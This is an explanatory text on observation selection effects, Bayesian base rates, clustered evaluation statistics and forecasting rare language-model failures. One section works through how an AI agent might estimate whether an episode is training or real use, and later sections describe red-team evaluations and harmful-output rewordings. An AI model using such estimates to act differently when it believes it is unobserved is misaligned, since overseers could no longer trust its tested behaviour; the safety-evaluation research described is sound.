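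An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because some cases could not be observed, or were less likely to be observed than others. It can occur even if nobody chooses a case for its content. If an assistant calls 500 hospitals and mentions only that at least one has the stricter guideline, the chance of that message is almost 100% if the guideline is common and 99.3% if it is rare, so the message is very weak evidence of either. Reporting how many hospitals had the guideline would fix this, since 5 out of 500 would clearly suggest that it is rare and 450 out of 500 that it is common. Selection can also be partial, as when developers are more likely to hear about large hospitals than small ones.

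### Laplace's rule of succession

The true share of hospitals, p, need not be 90% or 1%. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. If s out of n independent draws have had some property, his rule of succession gives the next one a probability of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

of having it too. After a single draw with the property, this is 2/3. The chance of that draw was p, so the probability density over p changes from flat to 2p, and the average of p under the new density is ∫ 2p² dp = 2/3.

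If the case was deliberately selected, the assumption that the chance of seeing it was p fails. If the developers were certain to see a case, that chance was 1 for every p above zero, so the density stays flat and the answer stays at its initial value of 1/2. If there is an even chance that the case was deliberately selected, the answer is 5/9.

The flat starting point is a separate assumption that also matters a good deal. It gives only a 1% chance that p is below 1%, so someone who uses the rule has almost ruled out rarity before looking at any evidence.

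### Life on Earth

Anyone who wonders how often life arises on planets like Earth lives on a planet where it did. Brewer (2008) points out in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that our presence fits equally well with life being rare or common, because we would find ourselves on an inhabited planet even if there were only one. The Bayes factor between these two hypotheses from our existence alone is therefore 1.

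Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists have inferred that it starts easily. Selection effects weaken this inference too, because if intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, they can arise only on planets where life started early.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put this effect into the calculation. They assume that life begins at a constant rate λ while conditions allow. Write t₁ for the time from the start of habitability to the first evidence of life, and t₂ for the longest delay that would still have left time for observers to evolve. Given that life began early enough for us to exist, the chance that it began as early as the evidence shows is

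(1 − exp(−λ t₁)) / (1 − exp(−λ t₂))

The denominator corrects for selection. The expression is close to 1 for a very high rate and close to t₁/t₂ for a very low rate, no matter how low. A rate at which life arises once in the observable universe therefore fits the data as well as one at which it arises once per few hundred stars. The Bayes factor in favour of a very high rate over a very low one is about t₂/t₁.

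With dates that Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, t₁ is 0.2 billion years and t₂ is 3 billion, so the factor is 15. With conservative dates, t₁ is 0.8 billion years and t₂ is 0.9 billion, so the factor is 1.1. It would be 300 if life had appeared within 10 million years, but they know of no direct evidence that it did.

The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet was above 13%. Spiegel and Turner object that this analysis implicitly assumes all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand, as Laplace's rule does, and that this assumption produces most of the result. They prefer a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. When that prior covers rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years, and the optimistic dates are used, the probability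 of a rate below 1 per billion years falls from 50% to 12%. It would stay higher if the prior extended to lower rates. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) also find that the existence of life on Earth sets only a weak lower limit on the probability of life, and that the prior has the strongest influence on the answer.

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long intelligence takes to evolve. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) treats that time as another unknown and derives a minimum for the Bayes factor. Let T be the total time Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years, and t the time to the first evidence of life.

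Suppose first that life and intelligence are both slow to arise. All pairs of waiting times that add up to less than T are then about equally likely, and on a graph they fill a triangle of area T²/2. The pairs that fit the geological record fill a square with side t, because the true start of life could lie anywhere in that interval. The chance of the record is therefore 2t²/T². If life is fast and only intelligence is slow, only the second waiting time is in doubt, and the chance is t/T. Dividing the second chance by the first gives

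Bayes factor for fast life = T / (2t)

The formula needs a small correction when t is large. A faster rate for intelligence would only increase the factor, so this is a minimum.

| First evidence of life | Age (billion years) | t (billion years) | Minimum Bayes factor for fast life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils | 3.47 | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| Disputed carbon traces | 4.10 | 0.30 | 8.7 |
| Estimated date of the last common ancestor of all life | 4.20 | 0.20 | 13 |

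The last row comes from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. "Abiogenesis" is the origin of life from non-living matter, and "strong evidence" conventionally means a factor above 10 to 1. The factor stays above that threshold for any value of T, but Kipping warns that the new date for the common ancestor may not hold up.

Kipping rightly presents the factor as one that people with very different priors can accept, but to agree on the conclusion they must also agree on the prior odds. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against fast life would still be at about 77 to 1 against it after applying a factor of 13.

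The population a conclusion covers also matters. Kipping's calculation concerns what would happen if Earth's history ran again, and he notes that Earth's conditions might be very rare. Spiegel and Turner add that if the rate at which life arises differs between planets, observers are more likely to find themselves where it is high. Suppose life arises on half of all fertile planets and on one in a thousand of the others. If 1% of planets are fertile, 83% of inhabited planets are fertile. Inhabitants of a fertile planet who assumed that other planets were like their own would greatly overestimate how hospitable planets are.

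A second, independent origin of life would be much better evidence than the first. We were bound to observe life on Earth, so it can leave the odds between high and low rates unchanged, but our existence does not depend on life having begun elsewhere. Spiegel and Turner consider Mars, where life could have begun during a period of half a billion years. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years, the chance of life beginning there would be 1 in 2,000. Finding that it had begun there independently would thus favour a high rate over this one by about 2,000 to 1, and over still lower rates by more, which can nearly settle whether the rate is high.

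### The evolution of intelligence

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution on Earth to argue that intelligence is rare. The time evolution typically takes to produce intelligent observers has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter than that lifetime or much longer. If it were much shorter, observers should have appeared early in Earth's habitable period. They appeared late, which suggests that the typical time is much longer and that most suitable planets never produce observers.

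Carter called an evolutionary step "hard" if its average waiting time is long compared with the time available. He described the other steps as happening "effectively deterministically" (quoted in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, 2024). If intelligence requires n hard steps in a row, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. On the few planets that succeed, the average completion time is therefore n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Carter first assumed that this period was about 10 billion years and that Earth had used half of it, which suggests one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) shortened the period to 6 billion years, because the Sun will make Earth too hot sooner than he had assumed. On that estimate, Earth has used about five sixths of its time, and the best fit is five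 or six hard steps.

Kipping's 2020 analysis supports a milder conclusion. Our late arrival is only about one and a half times as probable if intelligence evolves at a very slow rate as it is on average over all possible rates. The timing nearly rules out fast evolution of intelligence, but it hardly helps us tell whether intelligence usually takes several billion years to evolve or almost never evolves at all.

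The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do so too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom reply that this argument overlooks a selection effect. They compare a hypothesis on which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one on which only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced it.

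Some evidence is not subject to the selection effect. Observers must find that each step needed for their own existence happened at least once, but they need not find that it happened twice, or that something irrelevant to their existence happened at all. For example, our existence did not depend on echolocation, so Earth can be treated as a random draw from comparable planets. If echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of those planets, finding it on Earth favours 100% by 100 to 1.

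For intelligence, the best evidence of this kind is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a trait in separate lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities independently. Evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

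Shulman and Bostrom note several limits to this evidence. All these animals share a planet and an ancestor with neurons, so luck in the planet's conditions or in the first nervous systems would have benefited every lineage. Their brains may also work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human level. No other lineage has reached that level, so convergence provides no evidence about the final steps to it. That absence is itself ambiguous, because the first species to reach human level may prevent others from doing so.

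Their other source of evidence is the timing of hard steps. They borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People try to pick five locks in one hour, and we hear only from those who succeed. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a typical success, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but each of the three hard ones takes 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look the same. We therefore can't tell from the successes how hard each hard step was, but we can learn something about how many there were, because the time remaining at the end is similar to the gaps between them.

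Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, which makes a large number of hard steps unlikely. If there were seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. They conclude that intelligence could still have been extremely hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many particular ways it could have been hard.

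### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

The claim that our existence favours neither hypothesis relies on a disputed principle. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

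Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room, knowing all this. One of them looks at the door and finds a number from 1 to 10.

| | Probability of heads before reading the number | Probability of heads after reading it |
|---|---|---|
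| Self-sampling only | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| With self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under self-sampling alone, waking up gives no information about the coin, because everyone in the reference class wakes up in either case. A low room number was certain after heads and had a 1% chance after tails, so it favours heads by 100 to 1. Under self-indication, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and the low room number then cancels this.

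Applied to the evolution of intelligence, self-indication favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that evidence of a trillion trillion to one against it would make no practical difference. They also note that under self-indication, anyone who gives a positive prior probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. That seems a good reason not to rely on the principle to settle an empirical question. Self-sampling also has an uncomfortable consequence, the Doomsday argument. If humanity will have a long future, we are among its very first members, so by the reasoning of the coin toss we should expect a short future.

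*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) attributes much of this disagreement to how the observer was selected. A prison has one block with two cells and another with six, numbered from 1 in each block. If a warden picks a block at random, then a random cell in it, and the cell is number 2, the chance that it is in the small block is 3/4. If a prisoner is instead equally likely to be in any of the eight cells and finds the number 2 on the door, the chance is 1/2, because each block has one cell 2.

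Each answer is correct for its own selection procedure. Garisto calls self-indication a "kludge factor" because it gives extra weight to larger groups even when something picked the group first. Developers can usually find out which procedure applied to hospitals or training records. The philosophical dispute persists because nobody knows of any procedure that selected us.

### The reference class problem

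How common something is depends on the group in which it is counted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 known hospitals follow the stricter chemotherapy guideline. The base rate, the share of a population with some property before anything is known about the individual case, is 5%. But 30 of the 100 hospitals with cancer wards follow the guideline, and only 4 of the 400 rural hospitals do. A rural hospital with a cancer ward belongs to all three groups, so its base rate could be 5%, 30% or 1%. The developers know of only two other rural hospitals with cancer wards, and one of them follows the stricter guideline.

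A traditional reply is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how many cases are enough, or which of two overlapping classes to use when almost no cases fall in both. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every major account of probability faces the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. In his view, probabilities are always relative to a condition. The 5% and the 30% are then relative to different conditions, so they don't contradict each other, and the hospital has no further, unconditional probability. The developers still have to decide which figure to act on.

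The problem is more severe for self-sampling, because observers can't check their answer against a record. In the coin toss, Shulman and Bostrom note that if the reference class contains only people who have found a number from 1 to 10, the number is no longer evidence and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. In earlier work, Bostrom applies the assumption to "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's experience, and accepts that choosing a class is partly a matter of judgement, like choosing a prior. He rejects both the widest and the narrowest classes because each leads to absurd inferences in some cases. Adding self-indication makes the choice largely irrelevant. A wider class gets more weight because it has more observers, but our own observations make up a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

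### Whether an episode is training or real use

The same counting applies to an AI system that has to estimate whether its present situation is a training episode or real use. Suppose a coding agent receives a request to delete a company's old database. Its developers trained it on 1 million episodes, 1% of which looked exactly like this one to the agent. Customers will use it 100 million times, and 1 in 10,000 of those uses will look the same. There are then 10,000 look-alike episodes of each kind, so the agent's starting credence that it is in training should be

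10,000 / (10,000 + 10,000) = 50%

Training makes up only about 1% of all episodes, but requests of this kind are a hundred times as frequent in training as in deployment, so one of them is about equally likely to come from either. If half of the look-alike training episodes contained a detail that never occurs in deployment, such as an impossible date, an episode without that detail would have a one-in-three chance of being training. More realistic training would instead make a well-calibrated agent less sure that real requests are real. If 5% of training episodes looked like this real request, the agent's credence that it was in training would rise to 83%.

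The two assumptions agree so far because the numbers of episodes are known, but they give different answers if the number of real uses is uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developers cancel the agent after training, so nobody uses it. With self-indication, the credence that this episode is part of training is 2/3. With self-sampling, it is 3/4 if the reference class is all episodes that look like this one, and 99% if the class is all the agent's episodes. The last figure is high because requests of this kind make up 1% of a cancelled agent's episodes but only about 0.02% of a released agent's.

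Garisto's distinction makes sense of these numbers. Imagine many such agents, half of them cancelled and half released:

| What a researcher does | Chance that the episode is training |
|---|---|
| Draws from all look-alike episodes of all agents | 2/3 |
| Picks an agent, then one of its look-alike episodes | 3/4 |
| Picks an agent, then any of its episodes, and happens to get a look-alike | 99% |

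The first two differ as an average over visits differs from an average over hospitals. If an agent should be right as often as possible across all the episodes in which it faces the question, its best answer is 2/3. This is a limited defence of self-indication, because it relies on a population of agents whose episodes someone could count, and there is no such population of universes.

How an AI agent should act depends on the harm it could do if it is wrong, as well as on how confident it is. Even if an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation, a 1% chance of destroying a real customer's data may be too high. AI agents have mistaken the real internet for a simulation before.

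### Self-sampling and alignment from human data

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, apply the self-sampling assumption to the data that developers use to make AI systems act as people want. They argue against "forward empirical" alignment, which fits a system to observed human behaviour before release. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer.

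They argue that this approach faces a dilemma over the reference class. If the class includes every environment relevant to deployment, a sample of only humans is biased and violates the self-sampling assumption. If it includes only human-related matters, the system can hardly generalise beyond them. They conclude that developers should rely more on principles stated in advance, such as consistency requirements on preferences, or correct systems after training.

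The argument confuses the people who judge with the situations they judge. If developers drew 10,000 situations at random from deployment and asked people to judge each one, the sample of situations would be representative even though all the judges were human. Human judges are a biased sample only if the aim is to learn the preferences of some wider group, which is usually not the aim for a system meant to serve people. The narrow side of the dilemma is also too strong, because a system can sometimes generalise beyond its training mix, for example under covariate shift with shared support. The warning is sound where support is missing, but because of the missing support rather than any principle about observers.

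The self-sampling assumption also fits poorly here. Observers use it to reason about their own position when they have no better account of how they came to be in it. Developers can find out how they recruited their raters, who was eligible and who declined, so they can use those facts instead.

Rodemann and colleagues make a stronger case when they use ordinary survey statistics. The list from which developers recruit raters may leave out part of the population, and those who decline may differ from those who take part. Suppose 40% of users prefer long answers, and these users are three times as likely as the others to give ratings. Then 67% of ratings will favour long answers, and collecting more ratings will not change that. Weighting could correct this if the developers knew the participation rates. Rodemann and colleagues observe that developers who make no assumption about the population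 are in effect making the strongest one, that the sample is sufficient as it stands. In the hospital example, leaving selection out of Bayes' rule likewise amounts to assuming a random draw. They also point out that people's preferences can change as they use AI systems, and weighting old ratings cannot correct for that.

The main experiment by Rodemann and colleagues does little to support the preference for stated principles. They compared two ways of choosing the next word in text from GPT2-XL, an older language model. One method scored higher on similarity to human-written text, and the other scored higher on a measure based on coherence and variety. Human evaluators preferred the second method by 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency. This is evidence that resemblance to human text is a poor proxy for quality. But the researchers judged quality by observed human preferences,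 the kind of data they want developers to rely on less. They also compared methods that are applied after training, so the experiment did not test the forward alignment they criticise most. Stated principles are also written by people, so developers would still have to ask whose judgements those principles represent.

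## How many independent settings the evidence contains

Developers who have observed a system thousands of times may still have few independent observations of it. Suppose the triage developers check their classifier on 100,000 visits to the first hospital and find an error rate of 5%. The standard error is 0.07 percentage points, so they know the error rate at that hospital almost exactly. But those visits all share the same nurses, equipment and guidelines, so together they amount to little more than one observation of hospitals in general. The developers would probably learn more about hospitals in general from 100 visits to a second hospital than from another 100,000 to the first.

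### The design effect

Call one visit, one conversation or one run of an agent an episode. Episodes from the same setting tend to have similar results, so an average over them is less precise than an average over the same number of independent episodes. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance of the average. If every setting supplies m episodes, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

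where ρ is the correlation between the results of two episodes from the same setting. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), which credits the formula to Kish (1965), gives an equivalent definition of ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between settings:

ρ = variance between settings / (variance between settings + variance within settings)

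The formula follows from adding up m correlated results. If each result has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average, σ²/m · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent episodes would give σ²/m.

Suppose developers have 1,000 episodes from each of 100 settings, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the 100,000 episodes are equivalent to 100,000 / 300.7 ≈ 333 independent ones. A calculation that ignores the settings would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of √300.7 ≈ 17. Ten episodes per setting would be equivalent to 270 independent ones, and no number of episodes from the same settings could be equivalent to more than 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333. Doubling the number of settings, with the same number of episodes in each, would double the equivalent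 number of independent episodes.

This loss applies to conclusions about settings in general. The formula also assumes that the 100 settings are a random sample. If the developers only want to know how the system performs in those 100 settings, every episode counts in full.

Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the classifier's error rate is 5% at half of all hospitals and 15% at the other half. The variance between hospitals is 0.0025 and the total variance is 0.09, so ρ is only 0.028. Yet 10,000 visits, 1,000 from each of ten hospitals, provide only about as much information as 350 independent visits.

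*Who Gets Named* (2026) examines when language models that cite sources name individual people. It used 2,400 answers, about 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, giving a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. Comparisons between models did not lose precision in this way, because every model answered the same prompts. A prompt that raises the rate of naming people for one model tends to raise it for the others too, so most of its influence cancels out, which makes the comparison more precise.

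Many standard tests of language models contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text or the same question in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate clustered standard errors for such tests, using the scores to estimate the correlation within groups. Each group counts as one observation if its scores always agree, and the result is the ordinary standard error if scores within groups are unrelated.

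*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case from an attempt to build a classifier that triages patients based on their own words in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program expanded each hand-written sentence into many rows by changing the greeting, the time expression and the closing line. One sentence about a fever with a rash became 446 rows, all labelled urgent. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows, but they came from only nine hand-written sentences. The project's specification asked for a million examples, which took 130 seconds to generate. But its quality rules allowed at most 50 rows per sentence, so a million rows would have needed 20,000 hand-written sentences, and the project had 165.

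Bayizere counts the 446 rows as a single observation. This is correct for the label, which never changes, but a classifier's answers can vary between rows. Capitalisation alone changed one model's answer for 31.5% of inputs. But even if ρ were 0.5 instead of 1, the nine sentences would be equivalent to at most 18 independent observations.

The same grouping matters when developers split data into training and test sets. In one of the project's early evaluation splits, every test row used a phrase that also appeared in training. To avoid this overlap, developers have to hold out whole sentences, or whole hospitals, instead of individual rows.

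### Size-biased sampling

Settings seldom supply equal numbers of episodes. Suppose nine settings supply 10 episodes each and a tenth supplies 910. The tenth setting then accounts for 91% of the episodes. Drawing episodes at random is size-biased sampling of settings, because the chance of drawing a setting is proportional to its number of episodes. The mean here is 100 episodes per setting, but a randomly drawn episode comes from a setting with 829 episodes on average.

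If the system succeeds on 95% of episodes in the large setting and 50% in each of the others, its success rate is 91% averaged over episodes and 54.5% averaged over settings. A developer who uses the 91% figure to predict how the system will do in a new setting will greatly overestimate its success rate there.

Weighting each episode by 1/mⱼ, where mⱼ is the number of episodes from its setting, corrects this by giving every setting the same total weight. If the settings will make up unequal shares of deployment, the weight is sⱼ/mⱼ, where sⱼ is the setting's share. This is importance weighting applied to settings, and here it can even improve precision. With ρ at 0.3, an average that weights the ten settings equally is about as precise as an average of 28 independent episodes. The unweighted average over episodes is only as precise as an average of 4, because it depends almost entirely on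 one setting.

A setting's size can also affect whether it enters the data. If a researcher finds users by drawing conversations at random, someone with 100 conversations is about 100 times as likely to be included as someone with one. The researcher therefore needs to weight each user by 1/(number of conversations) when averaging over users.

### The rule of three

Developers often test a system and see no failures at all. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

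(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the classifier makes no mistake on n independent visits, its error rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 visits. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is better when n is small. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975. Since 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate, it is high in a small trial even if the drug is harmless.

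*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the detection was. If testers notice only 60% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 5/n.

Dependence can make the limit far too low. For the 100,000 episodes from 100 settings, the rule appears to give a limit of 0.003%. But if the system fails on every episode in some settings and on none in others, each setting is a single trial, and the limit is about 3%. Counting settings is the safe choice. Using the effective sample size of 333 would give 0.9%, but that figure depends on ρ, the strength of clustering among failures, which cannot be estimated from data with no failures. Bayizere's 17,942 rows contain only nine independent trials by the safer count, so a perfect score on them would still allow an error rate of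 up to 28% on new sentences.

The limit also applies only to the population that the trials came from. Even with independent trials from the right population, a test without failures is weaker evidence of a lower failure rate when failures are rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this by comparing a given failure rate with half that rate, for a test of 520 prompts. A test without failures is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%. The factor falls to 1.3 for rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, and to 1.003 for 0.0005% and 0.001%, which is practically no evidence.

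Kaur, who works at a security company's laboratory, also finds that when comparing two possible failure rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the higher rate is above about 0.13%. Both results can support the same conclusion. With 520 prompts and a choice between 1% and 0.5%, both favour the lower rate, because the higher one would typically produce about five failures, but the clean result favours it more strongly.

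### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of 1 million contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 10%

Suppose an AI system fails in 1 of every 10 million conversations, and testers sample 1 million independent conversations. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. At the true rate, a service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 failures. Testers would need to sample 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

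The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two in a footnote about a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk. These queries would produce an average of one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

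*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too small to estimate by plain sampling. One alternative, used by Angell and colleagues, is to make failures more common by altering a model's internal activations, sample the altered model's answers to a query, and then apply importance weights to recover the original model's failure rate. On benchmarks, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method estimates the risk for a single query, so developers still have to know which queries users will send.

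Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They draw prompts from a fixed distribution, keep those with the most severe results, generate more prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, and 20% of the final prompts produce the failure, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 20% = 0.02%. Unlike an ordinary search, which only collects failures, this method also estimates how common they are. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

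### Forecasting the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, extrapolate from a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measured even if every answer in the test was harmless, so a query that "nearly" causes a failure is still informative.

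They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out very small values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of such scores has one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ satisfies

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, and extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast.

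If one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least p, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, it will be −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries in which none seemed dangerous would thus predict that the worst of 100,000 will produce the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

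The main experiments concerned requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the simulated deployment. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

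| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold (tests of 1,000) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (tests of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a forecast was typically off by a factor of 50. The method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72% of the time. It underestimated that probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

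These results support extrapolating to more queries, up to about a thousand times the number tested, but not to other kinds of query. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and in the misuse experiments, one model wrote both sets for each substance in response to the same instruction. They say that they did not study distribution shift and that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. They hope that past usage will often be representative of future usage.

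### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues removed one weakness by estimating the probability of any answer that an automated judge classifies as harmful, instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. They had a model reword each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, then put a random 30% of the 7,725 results in the test set and the rest in the deployment set. Estimates from the test set predicted the highest risks in the deployment set well.

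This task was easier than it sounds because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split put versions of almost every query in both. The chance that all 25 versions of a given query ended up in the deployment set was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. The versions were far from identical. Rewording one query about spreading xenophobia raised one model's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. But the experiment didn't test the forecast on queries about new subjects, as holding out whole queries would have done.

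The forecast did worse on queries from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. Both sets were random parts of the same pool, so a shift in distribution cannot explain the error.

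All eleven tests were misses, but they were not independent, because the models came from two families and the prompts from one dataset. The finding does show that the method can fail on natural prompts even when its central assumption about the distribution holds.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several sources. Random noise in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only a minority of forecasts were too low. A tail that curves away from the straight line can push the forecast either way. If the test is missing a rare kind of input, the forecast is too low. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts contained none of them 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 contained at least one 94% of the time. When the test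 contained none, the line described only the ordinary attacks. Real prompts probably include more such rare kinds than queries written by one model on request, which may be why the method did better in the original experiments.

Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment, and a gentler version cut it about threefold on the WildChat prompts. They tested the remedy only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk.

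A shift between test and deployment adds further error. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, the squared error of the untrained model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, if the deployment is large enough. Finding that most of the test data resembles most of deployment therefore guarantees nothing about the rarest failures.

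## Audits that compare a dataset with the population it should stand for

The forecasts of rare failures assumed that test queries and deployment queries came from the same distribution. Developers have two basic ways to check how well two collections of data match. An attribute audit compares how often each value of a known attribute, such as a patient's age, a photograph's country or a scanner's make, occurs in the dataset and in an outside reference, such as a census or patient registry. A classifier audit trains a classifier to tell which of two datasets each record came from. If the classifier does no better than guessing on new records, the datasets are hard to distinguish on the features it used.

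### Attribute audits

Suppose patients over 75 make up 20% of the triage classifier's training records but, according to registries, 30% of arrivals at the ten hospitals. The dataset then under-represents them by a factor of 1.5. If age were the only difference between training and deployment, 1.5 would also be their importance weight.

Auditors often compare one attribute at a time, which can hide large gaps. If half of all patients are old and half are women, a dataset with equal numbers of old men and young women matches both figures but contains no old women.

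In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues audited ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections of photographs that developers commonly use to train image classifiers. They inferred the country of each photograph from accompanying text and web-address data. Of the ImageNet photographs they could place, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. For Open Images, the figures were 32%, 1% and 2%. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, while China and India have about 18% each.

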